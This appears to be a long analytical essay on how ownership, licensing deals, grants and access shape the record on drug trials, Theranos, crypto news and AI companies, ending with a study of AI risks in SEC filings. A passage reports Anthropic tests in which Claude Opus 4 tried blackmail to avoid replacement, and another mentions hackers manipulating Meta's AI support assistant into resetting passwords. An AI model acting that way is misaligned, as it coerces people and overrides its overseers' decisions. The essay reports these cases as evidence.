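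Anyone who looked beyond the journal could have found reasons for doubt. Sasich (2015), in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, notes that the FDA's website had shown since 1998 that paroxetine lacked proof of safety and effectiveness in children. In 2002 an FDA officer reviewed the trial and judged it a failure, because neither of the drugs tested had clearly beaten the placebo. Few prescribers can have noticed the FDA's findings. Doshi (2015), in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*, cites the New York attorney general's estimate that US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year. The company's marketing had promised "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

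New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, reports that litigation documents showed an employee of a medical communications company had drafted the 2001 paper. The paper had thanked her for "editorial assistance". Its authors deny that anyone ghostwrote it, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges on several matters, including an allegation that it had helped to publish a misleading article about the trial.

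Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) then reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*. Their access to case report forms let them check how events had been categorised. For example, a doctor might write on a form that a 15-year-old has talked about killing himself. Someone assigns the event to a category, a statistician counts the events in each category, the company summarises the counts in a long report, and the authors shorten the report into an article. A critic can question the wording with only the article and check the arithmetic with the company's report, but needs the form to find out whether the event was put in the wrong category.

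Retraction Watch (2015) reported that GSK posted about 77,000 pages of these forms after negotiation. Le Noury and colleagues found that the original team had recorded some suicidal behaviour under milder labels such as changeable mood. After Le Noury's team reclassified these events, the paroxetine group had clearly more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than the original article had suggested.

The forms mattered less for assessing the drug's benefits. Using the outcomes specified in the trial's plan, Le Noury and colleagues found that scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. This confirmed the FDA reviewer's conclusion from 13 years earlier. Raw data were therefore most valuable on harms, where Cochrane's comparison of company-funded and independent trials was least informative.

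The reanalysis also had limits. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, a US report on the use of trial data, notes that the team had forms for 34% of the patients (about 93) and relied on the company's coding for the rest. Sorting a patient's behaviour into categories also takes judgment, and one of the team, Jon Jureidini, had worked as a paid expert for a law firm in a class action over the trial. His paid work is as fair an objection to the reanalysis as Keller's company funding is to the original. The advantage of the 2015 analysis is that the records exist, so a third team could recode the same forms.

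The journal put no warning on the 2001 article for another decade. In September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, it published an "expression of concern", an editor's alert to readers. By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the journal's own review was still under way.

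Turner and colleagues found that journals had presented some antidepressant trials as successes when the FDA had judged them failures, and this pattern has not disappeared. The psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy spent more than 200 hours on agency documents, trial records and legal filings about Auvelity, a newer antidepressant. In November 2026, his *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* argued that a leading psychiatry journal had presented that trial as clearly positive.

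### Theranos and the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*

Theranos was a Silicon Valley company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run scores of medical tests on a drop of blood from a finger prick. The business magazine *Fortune* put her on its cover in June 2014, and the *New Yorker* published a long profile that December. Both writers interviewed Holmes, but neither had the laboratory's records, so their accounts of the technology depended largely on what the company chose to tell them.

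The *New Yorker*'s admiring profile described Holmes's explanation of her machine as comically vague. A pathologist who read it grew suspicious and contacted John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Former employees told Carreyrou that Theranos's device handled only a small fraction of the tests the company sold. His front-page article appeared on October 15, 2015, 16 months after the *Fortune* cover. The same day, Roger Parloff, who had written the *Fortune* story, called the new report "deeply disturbing" in *Are the Wall Street Journal’s allegations about Theranos true?* (2015). Prosecutors charged Holmes with fraud in 2018. By then, she had raised almost a billion dollars from investors, according to MPR News' *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018).

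One of those investors was Rupert Murdoch, the executive chairman of News Corp, which owns the *Journal*. According to a CNN report on the website of the television station KEYT, Holmes later admitted in court that she had gone to Murdoch to try to stop the story, which the *Journal* published anyway.

The *Journal* did not report Rupert Murdoch's stake in Theranos until November 2016, 13 months after Carreyrou's first article, when it put the amount at about $100 million, according to *Rupert Murdoch Might Have Sunk $100 Million Into Theranos* (Samuelson, 2016). Carreyrou later obtained documents from an investors' lawsuit that showed a stake of $125 million, Fortune (2018) reported. Readers who knew about the investment in October 2015 should have found the article more convincing, since it was damaging to the paper's owner.

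Reliance on access to the company distorted coverage of Theranos more than media ownership did. *Fortune*'s reporter had no known stake in Theranos and got the story wrong. *The Wall Street Journal*, whose owner had invested heavily in the company, got it right because its reporter, John Carreyrou, had sources the company didn't control. But one front-page investigation is weak evidence of how an owner affects smaller stories, which an editor can drop without anyone outside noticing.

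### Two newsrooms and one crypto fortune

In the autumn of 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried ran both FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. On November 2 the trade news site CoinDesk published *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur* (2022), which described a private document that listed $14.6 billion in assets for Alameda, much of it in FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. Four days later the head of Binance, a competing exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The price collapsed, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

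The story also hurt CoinDesk's owner, Digital Currency Group. Lopatto (2022) reported in *How CoinDesk’s FTX scoop left a hole in its corporate overlord* that the group's lending business, Genesis, had $175 million stuck in FTX. Genesis filed for bankruptcy in January 2023, owing creditors at least $3.4 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023), though it had been in trouble before FTX failed. Some CoinDesk journalists received pay that rose with the parent's share price, so the story may have reduced their own bonuses.

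It is tempting to read this as proof that the newsroom would publish whatever it cost the owner. The evidence is weaker than that, because the journalists hadn't foreseen the cost. "We didn't know it would lead to all this," a deputy managing editor told Lopatto. When Lopatto asked the chief content officer which stories he wished CoinDesk had about its parent, he said the question was "a little too close to the bone". (Lopatto is an admirer of CoinDesk and once worked with its editor-in-chief, which makes her an unlikely person to exaggerate its weaknesses.)

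Readers of The Block, a competing site, couldn't have known that its chief executive, Michael McCaffrey, had borrowed $43 million from Alameda in three loans. The Block reported that he used $12 million to buy out other investors in 2021, $15 million to help run the business, and $16 million to buy property in the Bahamas. Axios revealed the loans in December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt, and McCaffrey resigned.

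McCaffrey denied trying to influence coverage of Bankman-Fried or his companies, and the editor-in-chief backed him, according to Flashes & Flames' *McCaffrey quits The Block in SBF crisis* (2022). His successor said that nobody else at the company had known about the loans. If so, the loans could not have made reporters cautious. McCaffrey could still have steered their coverage, though no evidence of that has emerged. The money also helped to keep the newsroom open, which matters even if every article was fair. Choosing which outlets to fund is a kind of selection, much like Holman and Bruner's drug company choosing among honest researchers.

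CoinDesk's later history is a rough test of an owner's influence, because the owner changed while some of the editors stayed. Digital Currency Group cut off CoinDesk's funding, and the site laid off nearly half its staff in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Bullish, a crypto exchange, bought it that November and promised to respect its independence. A year later CoinDesk published an article about Justin Sun, a crypto billionaire who had paid $6.2 million for an artwork made of a banana taped to a wall, then eaten the banana on stage. Sun's company, Tron, was sponsoring CoinDesk's main conference.

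*CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that Bullish made the editors delete the article after Sun's team complained, although it appeared to be accurate. The head of CoinDesk's editorial committee resigned. Within weeks the company dismissed three top editors, including two who had worked on or overseen the FTX coverage. According to CJR's *The Lessons of Crypto Media* (2025), its chief executive called this a planned layoff unrelated to the dispute. The timing casts some doubt on that explanation, but Bullish was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had a reason to cut costs.

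### Who supplied the corrections

| Case | Starting point | What brought the facts out | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tobacco research | Frank Statement, 1954 | Leaked files, then court settlements | 41 to 44 years |
| Study 329 | Journal article, 2001 | Lawsuits, then patients' records | 14 years |
| Theranos | Magazine cover, 2014 | Former employees | 16 months |
| The Block | First loan, 2021 | Sources, after the lender's bankruptcy | Over a year |
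| Alameda | Balance sheet, June 2022 | A leaked document | 4 months |
| Wigand interview | CBS's decision, 1995 | Sworn testimony | 3 months |

In all six cases, the correction depended on someone who had a record or first-hand knowledge that the interested party could no longer control. Reporters were essential in several cases, but they did best when an insider or a court gave them something to check. Corrections came quickly when many people knew the facts, as Theranos's laboratory staff did, and slowly when the proof was in a company's archive and outsiders needed a court order or years of negotiation to see it.

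Litigation also added detail about the financial ties. Documents from the investors' lawsuit gave a higher figure for Murdoch's stake than the *Journal* had printed, and Holmes confirmed in court that she had asked him to stop the story. The lawyers who questioned Study 329 represented people with claims against its sponsor, which gave them a reason to read thousands of pages that neutral readers had ignored. A forecaster should discount such a lawyer's summary of a document far more than the document itself.

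The owners all had something to lose, but they behaved differently. Murdoch didn't stop the Theranos story, CBS's management held back the Wigand interview, and Bullish, which had a conference sponsorship to lose, removed an article. The size of the stake doesn't explain the difference, since Murdoch's was far larger than Bullish's. A better explanation may be whether editors could refuse. Bullish's editors protested in writing and lost, while nobody outside the *Journal* could make its editors drop their story.

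### The concealments nobody found

Case histories are usually about secrets that came out. If a cigarette company had shredded its files, or every former Theranos employee had kept quiet, the case would be missing from the table. So the cases can show how a financial tie distorts the record and how people correct it, but not how often a distortion goes uncorrected. They also leave out most of the newspapers that had a conflict of interest and reported the facts anyway, because people rarely write case histories about routine articles. Counting the uncorrected distortions or these newspapers would require a list made independently of the press, such as the car recall list.

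The delays in the table are probably also too short, because many long concealments may still be secret. Suppose that companies began two concealments every year from 1971 to 2020, one lasting two years and one lasting 40. By the end of 2020, 48 of the 50 short ones would have come out, but only the ten long ones that began by 1980. The average delay among the known cases would be about eight and a half years, although the true average would be 21.

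The bias is strongest in a young industry. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so all the secrets about it that are now public came out within about four years, no matter how many are still hidden. If a chatbot maker had been hiding a failure since that month, and the failure took as long to emerge as the truth about Study 329, the public would learn of it in 2036.

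## Ownership, payments and access in AI news and research since 2025

Courts and former employees eventually made the files of the tobacco companies and Theranos public. Most comparable files on AI companies are still private, so claims about the recent cases need more careful grading. A point counts as established if documents show it or both sides accept it. It is alleged if someone in a position to know has said it and the other side denies it or has not confirmed it. It is inferred if observers have only deduced it from timing or motive.

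### OpenAI's talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show that streams three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former entrepreneurs who started it in October 2024. According to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), they interview executives in a friendly way, trade industry gossip and bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds.

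OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for TBPN, but the price was reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026). The show has about 70,000 viewers an episode, so a price of $200 million would be nearly $2,900 per viewer. Its advertising brought in about $5 million in 2025. For 2026, Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* mentions a target of $15 million, while The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* reports that the team expected more than $30 million. The difference hardly matters, because OpenAI is closing the advertising business. It was paying for the hosts and for an audience of founders, investors and executives.

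OpenAI (2026) published a message to staff from Fidji Simo, its head of applications, saying that TBPN would run its own programming, choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protected this. She also placed the show in OpenAI's Strategy organisation, reporting to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and said she wanted to use the hosts' marketing talent outside the show. The hosts, Coogan and Hays, therefore also have the job of improving their owner's image.

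Neither side has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the hosts could enforce OpenAI's promise to TBPN, whether it would still apply after they left, or whether OpenAI could cut the budget after a programme it disliked. The Decoder argues that the promises contradict each other, since OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time. Bullish made CoinDesk a similar promise about a year before Bullish had the Justin Sun article deleted. By December 2026, OpenAI had owned TBPN for only eight months.

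OpenAI argues that interference would destroy what it paid for. Lehane told Semafor that the show will be more effective the more independent it is and the more people recognise that independence. Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*, similarly argues from experience that audiences care whether the people they trust are still producing something worthwhile, not who pays them. He runs media for HubSpot, a software company that has bought several newsletters and podcasts, and its strategy depends on his claim being true. He concedes that the usual ways of making money from an audience as small as TBPN's would make independence hard to sustain.

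An owner who wants a credible channel does have a reason not to dictate the daily running order. But the same owner may have a much stronger reason to interfere once every two years, when a story threatens the company, and an audience that has heard 500 programmes without interference would find it hard to notice when one has been changed.

In a CNN interview carried by ABC 17 News, Lehane also cited Westinghouse's ownership of CBS as a precedent, and compared the deal to sponsored content in news outlets and to sports teams' own channels. Westinghouse is an awkward example, since CBS held back the Wigand interview when Westinghouse was about to buy the network. The sports comparison is more useful, because viewers of a football club's channel know who owns it and don't expect it to break news of scandals at the club. If TBPN's viewers treat it the same way, the purchase will do the public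 record little harm. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, told NPR that the audience may take the show less seriously if it looks like a company mouthpiece.

### What changed after the sale

TBPN was not an independent source on OpenAI even before its sale in April 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent, and Coogan said on air that the two had known each other for about 13 years. The show also had ties to OpenAI's competitors, as the sponsors listed on its podcast page included Google's Gemini and the AI companies Cognition and ElevenLabs. The sale replaced a group of sponsors, any of which could leave without closing the show, with one owner that covers the whole budget. In the study of mutual fund recommendations, bias appeared at the magazines that depended most on fund advertising.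 By that standard, TBPN's conflict of interest has become worse, even though it no longer sells advertisements.

It is harder to say whether the coverage has changed, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of the show before and after the sale. The second job has begun. In May 2026 a co-host, Tyler Cosgrove, appeared in OpenAI's *On the Air with AI*, a behind-the-scenes video on the company's training site.

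The show's episodes are public, so a researcher could count how often executives from OpenAI's competitors appeared before and after the sale. If they were 30 of 600 guests in the six months before and 15 of 600 in the six months after, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. The drop would not prove that the hosts had turned anyone away, because the competitors might have refused to appear. Axios raised this possibility, asking whether the show could still get interviews with rivals.

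The count would also miss the more likely outcome, which is that the show changed little because its hosts already believed in the technology industry. The Information reported journalists' jibes that the hosts were too seldom critical to need editorial independence. OpenAI's purchase of such a show resembles Holman and Bruner's industrial selection. The money may matter mainly by keeping the show on the air and enlarging its audience, which Lehane says is a big focus of the deal. The Information's writer also recalled asking Hays the previous year about taking outside investment. Hays was sure they could raise $15 million within an hour, but believed that "it would destroy us".

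Ownership of the platform that carries a show matters too. Fans have suspected X, whose owner Elon Musk has been feuding with OpenAI, of showing TBPN's clips to fewer people since the sale. Semafor's *Is X downranking TBPN clips?* (2026) reported the suspicion but no evidence for it, so the claim is inferred. A researcher could test it by checking whether the clips lost more viewers on X than on YouTube after April.

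In another inferred case, Amazon struck major deals with OpenAI and then dropped a movie that portrayed Altman as a schemer, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump-Friendly Studio Abruptly Drops Movie About Tech Giant*. The timing fits a commercial motive, but studios drop films for many reasons, and the timing alone can't show which one applied.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Far more newsrooms have a licensing deal with an AI company than are owned by one. Digiday reported that OpenAI had agreements with more than 20 news organisations by spring 2025, when the *Washington Post* signed. Publishers rarely announce the sums, and most known figures come from press reports.

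The largest reported sums went to News Corp. Its own *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology. Press reports in 2026 put a second deal, with Meta, at up to $50 million a year. Together the two would bring in about $100 million a year, a little over 1% of News Corp's annual revenue of about $8.5 billion. That is about as small a share as mutual funds supplied at the newspapers where the economists found no bias. But licensing articles costs a publisher almost nothing, so most of the money is profit. The two deals equal about 7% of News Corp's roughly $1.4 billion in yearly operating profit before depreciation.

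Other publishers sued instead. The *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and six sister papers took OpenAI and Microsoft to court in April 2024, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI a year later. Several large publishers do both:

| Publisher | Has licensed content to | Has sued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity |
| *New York Times* | Amazon (reportedly $20–25 million a year) | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity |
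| Condé Nast | OpenAI | Cohere |
| Vox Media | OpenAI | Cohere |

The *Times* receives money from Amazon and benefits in court if OpenAI looks reckless, so it has a reason to cover Amazon leniently and OpenAI harshly.

The length of a deal could matter more than its size. Suppose a critical story lowers the chance that an AI company renews by ten percentage points, and that this effect halves every year. Newspaper A has a five-year deal worth $250 million and publishes the story with four years left. By renewal, the effect is about 0.6 points, so the expected loss on another deal of the same size is about $1.6 million. Newspaper B has a one-year deal worth $20 million and publishes just before renewal. Its expected loss on the same basis is $2 million, although its contract is less than a tenth the size. If A publishes a similar story in the last month of its deal, its expected loss is $25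 million.

The numbers are invented, and no one has shown that AI companies hold such grudges, but the example shows when to look for an effect. If News Corp's deal with OpenAI runs its full term, the pressure should be weakest in the early years and strongest around 2029. Evidence from car advertising complicates this, because newspapers seemed to favour steady advertisers over those that had spent heavily just before a recall. If AI deals work in the same way, coverage would soften gradually over the life of a contract rather than suddenly near its end.

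Digiday reported that newer agreements were moving away from explicit language about training data and towards the use of articles in search. An AI company may have little use for an archive once it has trained a model on it, but it needs a continuing supply of new articles to answer questions about current news, which gives the publisher more bargaining power at renewal. Search deals also make the publisher depend on the company for readers, since the company decides which sources its chatbot links to.

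Newsrooms say they are protected by disclosure and by the separation of journalists from the people who sign contracts. When Vox writes about OpenAI, it tells readers about its parent company's deal and adds, "Our reporting remains editorially independent." Vox Media's union complained in 2024 that management had announced the OpenAI deal to staff without warning. The complaint is some evidence for the separation, since reporters who don't know about a negotiation can't soften their stories to help it. But they do know about the deal once it is public, and disclosure has limits too, as the experiment with jars of coins suggested.

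### Grants and campaign money

Philanthropists also pay for AI journalism, and some of them think AI is dangerous. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, places early-career reporters in established newsrooms for about a year and helps pay them. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

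The industry objects that someone who believes AI could kill everyone is paying for reporters to cover AI. A company under scrutiny may reasonably ask whether a reporter on such a grant would pitch a story about a chatbot that works. The grant-makers reply that donors have no say over what fellows write and that the host newsroom edits the work.

A donor who never reads a draft can still influence coverage by choosing which subjects to fund, for example by paying for ten more reporters on AI harms. If reporters on these fellowships write 200 accurate articles a year about AI failures, incident trackers will record more failures even if no more are occurring. Whether this distorts the record depends on what was missing before. A newsroom that couldn't afford an AI reporter was probably missing real incidents, so the grant may make the count more accurate. Comparing fellows' stories with those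 of colleagues on the same desk would show whether the fellows' work is more negative, but not whose coverage is more accurate.

A single publication can have financial ties to competing AI companies. Future Perfect, a section of Vox, has told readers that one of its funders is a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, while Vox's parent company receives money from OpenAI. An article there criticising OpenAI would conflict with the tie to OpenAI but align with the tie to Anthropic.

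Campaign money is the most visible of these payments because US law requires political committees to name most of their donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), formed in 2025 to help elect candidates who favour the AI industry. It has spent tens of millions of dollars, much of it against candidates who want stricter regulation or limits on data centres. One of its backers is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which launched its own short-lived technology website, Future, in 2021.

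OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised an AI super PAC $50 million. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Brockman is withdrawing his support after a backlash. The pledge is established, since the super PAC announced it. The evidence for the withdrawal comes from a newspaper that is suing OpenAI, but that is a weak reason to doubt a claim Brockman could easily correct. On the other side of the debate, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

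Political advertising affects which AI stories local reporters hear about and which experts are available for comment, though incident databases don't record it. An expert whose organisation takes money from either side has a financial tie, and the study of medical news found that reporters often leave such ties out.

### Research that OpenAI staff say it held back

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. The article cited a farewell message in which Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI's economic research team, told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Four people whom WIRED did not identify made the more specific charge that the company had become guarded about unfavourable findings.

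OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, addressed the complaint in an internal memo. He wrote that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects, but that since it puts AI into the world, it should also take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. A spokesman said the team does rigorous work to help the public understand AI's effect on the economy.

It is established that an economist on the team saw a conflict between research and advocacy, and that management knew of the concern. It is only alleged that managers held back findings because they were unfavourable. Four unnamed sources are stronger evidence than one, but they may all have worked on the same small team and heard the same story, in which case their accounts are not independent. WIRED's publisher, Condé Nast, has a licensing deal with OpenAI, so printing the story went against its financial interest,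 which makes the article slightly more credible.

In October 2026, three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

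The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A researcher who works with outsiders has to share something with them, and the company decides which information is sensitive. If every employee breaks these rules a little, managers could dismiss the outspoken ones without inventing a violation. Testing this would require checking whether OpenAI has also dismissed people who shared similar material but had raised no concerns, and only the company has those records. The researchers also have an interest in their account, since being dismissed for speaking out makes it easier to find work than being dismissed for carelessness.

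OpenAI's firing of AI safety researchers could make the public record more selective, whichever side is right. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers argued their dismissal would leave safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and that OpenAI responded by alleging a "breach of trust". Even colleagues who believe OpenAI's version learn that sharing information can get them fired, and may decide not to send a worrying result to a university collaborator.

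### Laboratories that publish bad news about themselves

Anthropic is usually cited as a contrast. In May 2025 it reported that its Claude Opus 4 model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of one version of an artificial scenario, in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it. A month later it published similar tests of 16 models from several developers and released the code so that others could repeat them.

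David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, frightening results help it by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks is a technology investor, so his accusation deserves less weight too.

The objection is a plausible explanation of why Anthropic publishes such results, but it has little bearing on whether they are true, since anyone with the code can run the tests. A strategic motive matters more for what the company doesn't publish. A company that wants regulation has a reason to publish dramatic findings about future dangers, which apply to all its competitors. It has less reason to publish dull findings about its own product, such as how often it gives customers wrong answers about their tax, because these reduce its sales and help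 people it has harmed to sue.

By that test, one of the more credible admissions is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that each week 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The figure was bad publicity for OpenAI's own product. But OpenAI published it two months after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company, and alongside a claim that a new version of the model handled such conversations better. The lawsuit may explain the timing, and OpenAI may have been willing to publish the figure because it could also report an improvement. OpenAI's economists and its mental health researchers may also have worked under different rules, so the admission doesn't refute WIRED's report.

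### Who gets in

A few public cases show how reporters depend on AI companies for access. Karen Hao wrote a critical profile of OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she says that the company then refused to speak to her for three years. Hao is the person best placed to report the refusal, but the claim that her profile caused it is an inference, though a strong one.

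Altman himself provided better evidence of selective access. Shortly before Hao's book came out, he posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about him and the company, and he named the writers as Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, not Hao. The selective access is established because Altman controlled it and announced it. He is entitled to choose his interviewers, and a writer without interviews may do better reporting, as John Carreyrou did on Theranos. But most reporters on a daily deadline can't spend years finding former employees, and they can see that OpenAI didn't take part in the book of a reporter who did.

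AI companies routinely give some reviewers early access to a new model under an embargo, which bars them from publishing before a set time. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, disclosed that he had used GPT-5 for two weeks before its launch in August 2025. Early access gives reviewers time to test a model carefully, but the company's choice of reviewers can skew launch-day coverage even when every review is honest. Suppose 100 reviewers would divide evenly over a new model, and the company gives early access to 20 of them, 16 of whom liked its previous models and will like this one. On launch day, 80% of the detailed reviews are favourable. The other 80 reviewers publish a week later, when most readers have made up their minds.

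The best-documented case of restrictive terms is a research contract between OpenAI and Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model, in December 2024, with a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was paying. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also kept back a set of problems OpenAI had not seen so it could check the company's scores itself.

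## Company statements checked against outside records

Outsiders can rarely test an AI company's statements as cleanly as Epoch AI could with the mathematics problems it had held back. In a few cases, though, they can compare a company's statement with records that are harder for it to influence, such as hospital charts, a crash video or a tracker's list of incidents. A mismatch may come from the company's financial interest, or from the company and the outsiders measuring different things.

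### What companies tell their investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Their annual reports include a section on risks to the business, and a misleading statement there can lead to fines and lawsuits. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

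*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies' warnings about AI matched the harms that trackers had recorded. It used 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI system in at least one incident.

Companies can't know in advance which accident will happen, so the researchers compared kinds of harm instead of specific events. They sorted every incident, and every passage on AI harm in the filings' risk sections, into one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security weaknesses or false information. For each incident, they looked for its risk type in the company's filings at the time the harm began, and again in the company's next regular report.

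Two incidents at Google show how incidents are matched with the risks that its parent company, Alphabet, disclosed. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI might produce "harmful content", and it repeated the warning in its next annual report. Also in November 2024, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not warn of harm to the supply of news in either report.

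Only 1,901 of the incidents involved a company that had filed reports both before and after. They fell into four groups:

| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before? | Risk type disclosed after? | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Gemini's message to the student |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posting a strange image by itself |
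| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems collecting data on children |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | An Amazon warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear repellent and injuring workers |

The half that filings missed is spread unevenly across types of harm. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, which include malfunctions, false answers and security breaches. They did so for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of news, and concentration of power.

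A company could do well on this test by listing many risks, whether or not they resembled its own incidents. To allow for that, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. With the types shuffled, companies had warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms on average. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so chance can't explain how rarely companies warned of social system harms.

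Much of this is due to the law, which requires companies to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy or sell the shares. Under this standard, called financial materiality, harm to other people counts only if it might cost the company money. A crash brings lawsuits and recalls, but hardly anyone can sue when a search engine sends fewer readers to independent newspapers. Even when companies warned of system failures, they mostly described themselves as the victims. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the broad category of safety and malfunction, the matching passages mentioned nobody else who might be harmed.

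Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Company size also matters, because an injury in one warehouse may be too small, relative to Amazon's revenue, to affect its share price. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should also have to disclose the risks they pose to people, a standard known as impact materiality, or that public authorities should make such harms expensive through fines.

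The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, filings covered 42% of social system harms, because a warning about chatbot errors counted as a warning about damage to the news. When any mention of any AI harm was enough, coverage rose to 67%, compared with 80% for system failures. The researchers have good reasons to prefer the finer sorting, and social harms had lower coverage every time, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the categories.

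The matching is also generous to companies, because almost half of the valid matches in a sample of covered incidents relied on a general sentence. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about the false answers its Bing chatbot gave.

### Why a missing warning is not a cover-up

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found a similar figure using a stricter method. They checked 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, involving 21 companies, against each company's filings over the following 12 months. The filings specifically mentioned four incidents and described a direct legal consequence of three more. The two studies share many incidents, so their findings aren't independent. The few substantive disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal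 legal action, including reported effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise.

The absence of an incident from a company's filings is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company's AI system has injured someone. If companies report 1.7% of such events and never invent one, finding nothing in the filings should lower the estimate only to 19.7%.

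Companies' warnings about AI are not much more informative. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Companies seem to have added the warnings because AI was in the news after ChatGPT's release, or because their lawyers saw other companies adding them.

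A missing warning doesn't show that a company hid anything. All 950 missed incidents were already in public trackers, and the law doesn't require companies to disclose every harm. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a missing risk type as an absence of disclosure, not a violation.

Companies run a greater legal risk when they describe a harm as merely possible after it has happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors in this way about the misuse of users' data. A 2026 example is less clear-cut. Meta said in its January report that its AI work "may introduce" vulnerabilities. In April, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to reset passwords and took over Instagram accounts. In the report it filed on April 30, Meta said that the work had introduced vulnerabilities, but did not mention the hacked accounts.

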